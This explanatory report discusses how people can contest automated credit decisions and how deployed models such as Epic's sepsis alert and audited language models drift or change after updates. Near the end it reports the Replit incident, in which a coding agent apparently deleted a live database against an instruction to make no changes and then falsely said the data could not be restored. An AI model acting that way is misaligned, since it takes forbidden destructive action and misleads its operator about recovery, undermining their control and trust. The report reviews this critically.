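US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. A typical reason is "high debt-to-income ratio". *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) calls the rules under the Fair Credit Reporting Act one of the world's most developed systems of explanation. Consumers can also dispute errors in their credit records, and do so about 8 million times a year.

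An American applicant therefore gets a specific reason without asking. A European applicant may have to request an explanation, but can also demand that a human reconsider a fully automated decision. Disputing a record in the US can get the data corrected, but Stewart notes that it doesn't show the applicant whether the correction would have changed the lender's decision.

### What "high debt-to-income ratio" leaves out

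Suppose the refused applicant pays $1,400 a month towards debts. The lender's record shows the old salary of $41,000 a year, which makes the debt-to-income ratio 41%. The applicant now earns $48,000, so the true ratio is 35%.

A letter that gives only "high debt-to-income ratio" as the reason tells the applicant what kind of problem the lender saw, so they could pay off some debt and apply again. But they can't tell whether the lender considers 35% high or has the wrong figure, and they may spend months reducing a debt that was never the problem. If the letter also stated the salary the lender had recorded, they could tell which it was.

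In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a wrong ratio. The error could come from a clerical mistake, a faulty formula or outdated data. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved with a ratio below 38%". That would alert an applicant who knows their ratio is 35% to the error. But many changes could reverse a refusal, and the bank might mention a larger deposit instead. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to confirm their records.

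*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that advice on what to change to get a different decision assumes the original decision was right, which is what a person contesting it disputes. The paper adds that common explanation methods can reveal that a model makes mistakes about people similar to the applicant, but not that it made one about the applicant.

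For example, an explanation might show that the lender would have approved an otherwise identical application with an income $50 higher. If two people that similar deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. An explanation might also show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the estimated chance of repayment. That looks like a fault in the model, but it may not have affected the applicant's result, and nearly every model has faults.

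### What would help an applicant challenge the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving applicants the data the lender used, a way to test changed inputs, and information on whether equally good models would have produced a different decision. They would also let applicants submit facts the model didn't use. The examples below use invented results to show what each could do for the refused applicant.

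| Addition | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The data used | The salary is out of date | Whether the correct salary would change the decision |
| Testing changed inputs | With $48,000, the estimate rises from 71% to 83%, above the required 80% | Facts for which the model has no input |
| Decisions of equally good models | 30 of 100 models would approve the loan | The old salary, because every model would use it |
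| New evidence | The new job is permanent | How much that should raise the estimate |

A proven data error gives the applicant the strongest case. If the lender's model would approve the loan when given the correct salary, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning the model it uses for every other applicant.

Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models would refuse this applicant and 30 would approve. At least 30% of the models must be wrong, because 30 are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound in general, assuming that the applicant's data are accurate.

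The 30% is the minimum chance that a model picked at random would get this applicant wrong. It is not the chance that the refusal was wrong, because the 30 models that would approve may be the mistaken ones. The split is a good reason to have a person look at the file, but a weak one for reversing the decision automatically. Agreement among the models would not prove much either, since they can all give the same wrong answer, as in the closed factory example.

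Testing changed inputs is most useful when an applicant suspects that the model relies on something it shouldn't. Stewart describes a hypothetical 58-year-old applicant, Maria. A hiring system scores her at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60, but changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Under Stewart's proposal, the employer would then have to justify the difference. People could request access within 30 days of a decision and run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made it.

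Letting the applicant choose the tests matters because a company can select explanations that make it look good. But the number of possible tests grows quickly when characteristics are changed in combination. Huang and Grote point out that a system might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. Five characteristics with one alternative each give 31 combinations to test, and six give 63, which exceeds Stewart's limit.

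### Objections and replies

Lenders would bear most of the cost, because they would have to train extra models that all meet their fairness standards and read any evidence applicants send. Stewart replies that few people use such rights. Among about 200 million consumers, there are 8 million credit disputes a year, which cost $40–80 million in total at $5 to $10 each. But those disputes are about records, and handling them may cost less than letting people test a model. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that a company that can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. That is persuasive for mortgages, but less so for small loans, where a human review could cost more than the lender earns. Showing applicants their own data is cheap for both kinds of loan.

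Applicants might also use the tests to learn which false answers would get them a loan. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are often better placed to exploit this knowledge, which could worsen inequality. Stewart would limit the number of tests, and notes that testers in the US have checked landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar worries. A lender can also ask for proof. Learning that a $48,000 salary would be enough doesn't help an applicant whose payslip shows $41,000.

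Companies could also cheat by making the model behave better in tests than in real decisions. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and logs that record any difference between the two. As with other audits, inspectors would need access to more than the system's answers to detect some kinds of substitution.

Lenders may also object that all this would expose trade secrets. The GDPR's recitals say that access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but State and colleagues cite guidance from European data protection authorities saying that companies can't use trade secret protection as an excuse to withhold information. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice required a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

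The burden on applicants is harder to remove. They may know everything about their finances without knowing which fact matters. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who needs a doctor to ask the right questions, and suggest providing case workers. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests, plain-language results and publicly funded help. These measures would add to the cost, and Huang and Grote leave open how much would be reasonable.

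Another objection is that all this demands more of software than of human officials. Stewart replies that a court can question a human decision-maker but can't take testimony from a model. It is also easy to rerun a model with one input changed, whereas a loan officer can't reliably say from memory how they would have decided if one fact had been different.

### What an appeal needs

An applicant's main way to get a wrong decision corrected is to appeal, which, unlike undoing an agent's change to a file, depends on persuading someone that there was a mistake. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. People may get no reason for the decision, no evidence to dispute it with, nowhere to take their complaint, no standard that a reviewer must apply, or no correction when they win.

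A reviewer who reads the same draft and the same outdated salary will probably refuse the applicant again. The reviewer needs the new payslip, the authority to overrule the AI and a rule for when to do so. If the appeal succeeds, the lender should also correct the salary in its records, or the next application may fail for the same reason.

### Would knowing the model's uncertainty help?

Huang and Grote argue that information about a model's uncertainty can support an appeal even though it doesn't explain the decision. They distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies a reversal, and uncertainty seems better suited to justifying a review. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should entitle people to this information, though none of the court rulings they cite establishes this right.

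An applicant who knows only the 71% estimate has little to argue with. Saying that they will probably repay doesn't help when the lender refuses everyone below 80%. They would do better to show that the estimate is wrong for them. Knowing how many similar applicants were in the training data would help them argue this, and knowing the date of the salary record would help even more.

Uncertainty information could also discourage well-founded appeals. A model can give high confidence to an estimate based on a wrong salary, and an applicant who reads that the lender is "highly confident" may not appeal. A refusal letter that states a confidence level should therefore show the data behind it alongside and ask the applicant to check them.

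Most of this work is argument, and none of it tested whether telling applicants about uncertainty changes the outcome of their appeals. The nearest evidence is Stewart's analysis of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, which compares access to evidence with the quality of explanations. Among resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. When people had evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference, and they succeeded in 94% of cases whether they had a detailed explanation or none.

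The difference is large, but it doesn't show that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers tend to take on strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them. Stewart acknowledges both problems. One person also did all the coding, and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a strong case. Another 17 cases without access to evidence were still undecided. If all of them succeeded, the success rate in that group would rise from 9% to 64%. The paper's tables also give slightly different counts of resolved cases.

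Lawsuits are also very different from appeals to a lender. A direct test would randomly assign refused applicants to receive the reason alone, the reason with their data, or both plus a statement of uncertainty. Researchers would then count how many people appealed and how many won. They would also need to check which refusals were mistaken, because more successful appeals are an improvement only if the lender is reversing the right decisions.

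## Deployed systems: what happens when conditions or models change

A lender's accuracy figures and an auditor's findings describe an AI system as it was on a particular date. They can become false if the world changes while the model stays the same, as when the town's factory closed, or if the provider changes the model but keeps its name. The best-documented example of a change in the world comes from hospitals.

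### Sepsis alerts before the pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. It offers a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built this version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its weights were fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it could not adapt to new patients.

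The model's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019, and in 2021 they published a much lower AUC of 0.63. The model flagged almost one in five patients, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis (the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). It also missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

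The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Such alerts make a model look accurate without giving staff new information. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

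Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would also make the model miss more cases. Nurses could not have learned from the AUC on the information sheet that about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

### When the patients changed

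The Michigan test used data from before the pandemic, so it is an example of a figure that never suited the hospital rather than one that went out of date. Conditions changed in spring 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
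|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. The nurses could see that the number of alerts had risen, but an alert on a single patient looked the same as it had in February.

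It is less certain that the model had become less accurate. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, making many alerts spurious. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone could explain why a larger share triggered alerts. It can't explain the 43% rise in total alerts, but some of the additional alerts may have been correct. The study counted alerts but did not check whether they were correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

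Most changes are slower and harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a research model trained to predict sepsis using data from intensive-care patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case than it would have originally and raise seven more false alarms. A nurse would be unlikely to notice these extra errors unless someone counted them.

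Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A score of 20 would be above the threshold at Michigan and below it at the other three. At these thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at a hospital in Oregon. A nurse who moved between these health systems would have to relearn what the model's scores mean.

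All four systems had used the first version for alerts until they installed the second, so Michigan must have switched it back on after the pause. In August 2025, four years after the unfavourable test, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### When the provider changes the model

Updating a model can also confuse people who know it well. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes one cause, "update opacity", in which even experts can't say why the current version gives a different output for a particular input than an earlier version did. Suppose a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume that the newer diagnosis is right, because an update can raise average accuracy and still make the model less accurate in some cases.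 An ordinary explanation doesn't help either, since it covers only the current version.

Users also learn from experience when to trust a system. Hatherley cites research in which people working with an AI did worse after an update, until they learned how the new version behaved. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old version of the lender's AI gets 80 of 100 test applications right and the new one gets 88 right, including 72 of the original 80. Compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. Accuracy has risen by eight percentage points, but the new version makes eight errors in cases where loan officers had good reason to trust the AI. Requiring higher compatibility usually reduces the gain in accuracy.

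One objection is that human experts also change their advice, often without explaining why. Hatherley replies that people can ask a colleague for the reason, and that a change to one model can affect millions of decisions. For chatbots, the point about scale is the stronger of the two, because a chatbot will also give a reason when asked, though not necessarily the true one.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long an audit of language models stays accurate. Models from five providers read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later, and again five weeks after that, with 248,400 requests in all.

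Of the four models in the first audit, only a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. In 2025, it offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. In 2026, the difference was €12,966, and the model no longer favored French names over White American ones. Both changes are statistically significant if every response counts as a separate observation, but neither is in a stricter test that groups responses by founder name. With that grouping, only a joint test of all nine measured effects shows a change.

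The prompts were identical, so they didn't cause the difference. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it ran the model, and the 2025 records don't include the model name returned with each response. A rerun after five weeks showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation, but one rerun gives little evidence of how large that variation is.

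The replacement for a DeepSeek model changed more. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other graduates fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the gap in the chance of receiving any rose from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would have reported progress, while the average gap across all founders more than doubled. One broad finding did last, because every model in every run favoured elite graduates. (Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair.)

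New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The notice periods Facchini found in providers' documents are shorter, ranging from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement, although their stated period was six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog. A customer's software would have kept working, and an audit report on the older model would still have looked valid.

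### How to detect a change

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews ways to monitor a system's inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes. A deployer can also rerun a fixed set of old cases, as Facchini did. The times below are rough estimates for the lender and the hospital.

| What to compare | What it can reveal | What it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases, run again | A change by the provider | Any change in the world | Hours |
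| Recent inputs with earlier ones | Different applicants, patients or records | A new relationship between the same inputs and the outcome | Days to weeks |
| Recent outputs with earlier ones | A jump in alerts or refusals | Outputs that stay the same when they should change | Days to weeks |
| Predictions with outcomes | Whether accuracy or calibration has fallen | Cases whose outcome nobody learns | Days for sepsis, months or years for loans |

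Rerunning old cases is quick. One of Facchini's runs made 5,400 requests in just over an hour. But the lender needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam after several months. Some of those answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the exam the same day. The lender should therefore run its old cases twice on one day, count the decisions that differ, and check whether more differ after an update.

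Comparing inputs takes longer because enough new cases have to arrive. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes monitoring hospital data over a rolling 14-day window. Two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, which caused no detectable shift. Changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause one. Staff could easily have guessed the opposite. A shift in the inputs doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, so it is a reason to investigate rather than to switch the system off.

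Counting outputs would have worked well for the sepsis alerts. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 11% the week after the first COVID-19 case and 15% the week after that. Hospitals could have seen the rise on a simple daily chart at about the time the nurses began to struggle.

The first three comparisons would not detect the factory's closure. If applications from the town look the same as before, the model's estimates and confidence will also look the same, and several models would still agree with one another. Guan and colleagues note that monitoring confidence works poorly when a model is badly calibrated or when a change doesn't affect the score. Their review also describes models of kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well for nine years while their risk estimates drifted away from the real rates. A lender that checked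 only its AUC would miss the same fault, even though its 80% threshold would no longer correspond to a real rate of 80%.

Loan outcomes do reveal the closure, and the lender needs only a few of them. If 90% of borrowers still repaid, there would be only about a 1.3% chance of four or more defaults among ten loans. The lender can shorten the wait for repayments by counting missed monthly payments, or avoid it by asking local staff to report events such as a closure.

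### What to tell people, and whom

Every claim about accuracy should include the date, the system's version and the conditions of the test. With the Michigan results, a hospital could have told its staff in 2020, "In 2018–19, 12% of the patients flagged here had sepsis. Nobody has tested the alerts on patients with COVID-19." The second sentence matters more because it warns staff before anyone has new figures.

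A version name isn't always enough to tell whether a system has changed. The preference for elite graduates in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew noticeably within five weeks, although the model name returned with each response stayed the same. Facchini reran the test only once and can't rule out chance. But providers can alter safety filters, default settings or hardware without altering the model, so a deployer should record the version and keep its old test cases ready to rerun.

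A system can also warn people when an input is outside the range of its tests. This is useful for a single unusual case, such as a business loan sent to a model for personal loans. It wouldn't have helped much with the sepsis alerts, because each patient's fever was ordinary and only the mix of patients was new. Some busy clinicians also told Mingels and colleagues that they didn't want another pop-up. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a more sensible division of work, in which a hospital committee watches the totals and checks the model whenever equipment, software or the patient population changes. Clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and the committee tells them what it did about each report.

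Update notes would describe what changed in each new version, such as its accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley, who discusses them as "update cards", doubts they would solve the problem. They describe the model in general, so a doctor couldn't learn from them why a particular patient's diagnosis had changed. They would also give busy people more to read, and a developer who updates a system every other day could hardly keep up with writing them.

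This is a good argument against sending every note to every doctor. It is weaker for auditors, who mainly need to know that the system has changed so they can test it again. For loan officers, the lender could rerun old applications and list the types whose results changed most, for example, "Version 4 refuses more seasonal workers than version 3. Check these files yourself until March." Officers would then know where their experience no longer applies, though not why the results changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes shorten the period of extra mistakes after an update.

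### A wrong answer about recovery

People also need accurate information about recovery after something goes wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the live database despite an instruction to make no changes, then said the data could not be restored. Lemkin reportedly tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked.

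The tests described earlier found undo functions that failed when people expected them to work. Here the agent said the data couldn't be recovered when it could, which could have done just as much harm. Someone who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand, or overwritten the copy that made recovery possible. An operator should check any claim that a change can't be undone, and stop the agent from making further changes in the meantime.

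The incident shows that an agent can be wrong about recovery when it matters most, but not how often that happens or whether current agents still do it. The account also comes largely from one user's posts, and someone whose agent gave correct advice would have had little reason to write about it.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 50 incidents and found that 53% of the 36 with verifiable public sources were "silent", meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share could be much higher, because a silent failure that nobody discovers can't appear in such a list, however many incidents are collected. The labels are also debatable, since one of the leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was accounting software, not AI.

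The sepsis case is stronger evidence because the hospitals had kept records of every alert, including those from before anyone complained. Researchers could check agents' claims about recovery similarly, by logging each time an agent says something can or can't be restored and then attempting the recovery on a copy.
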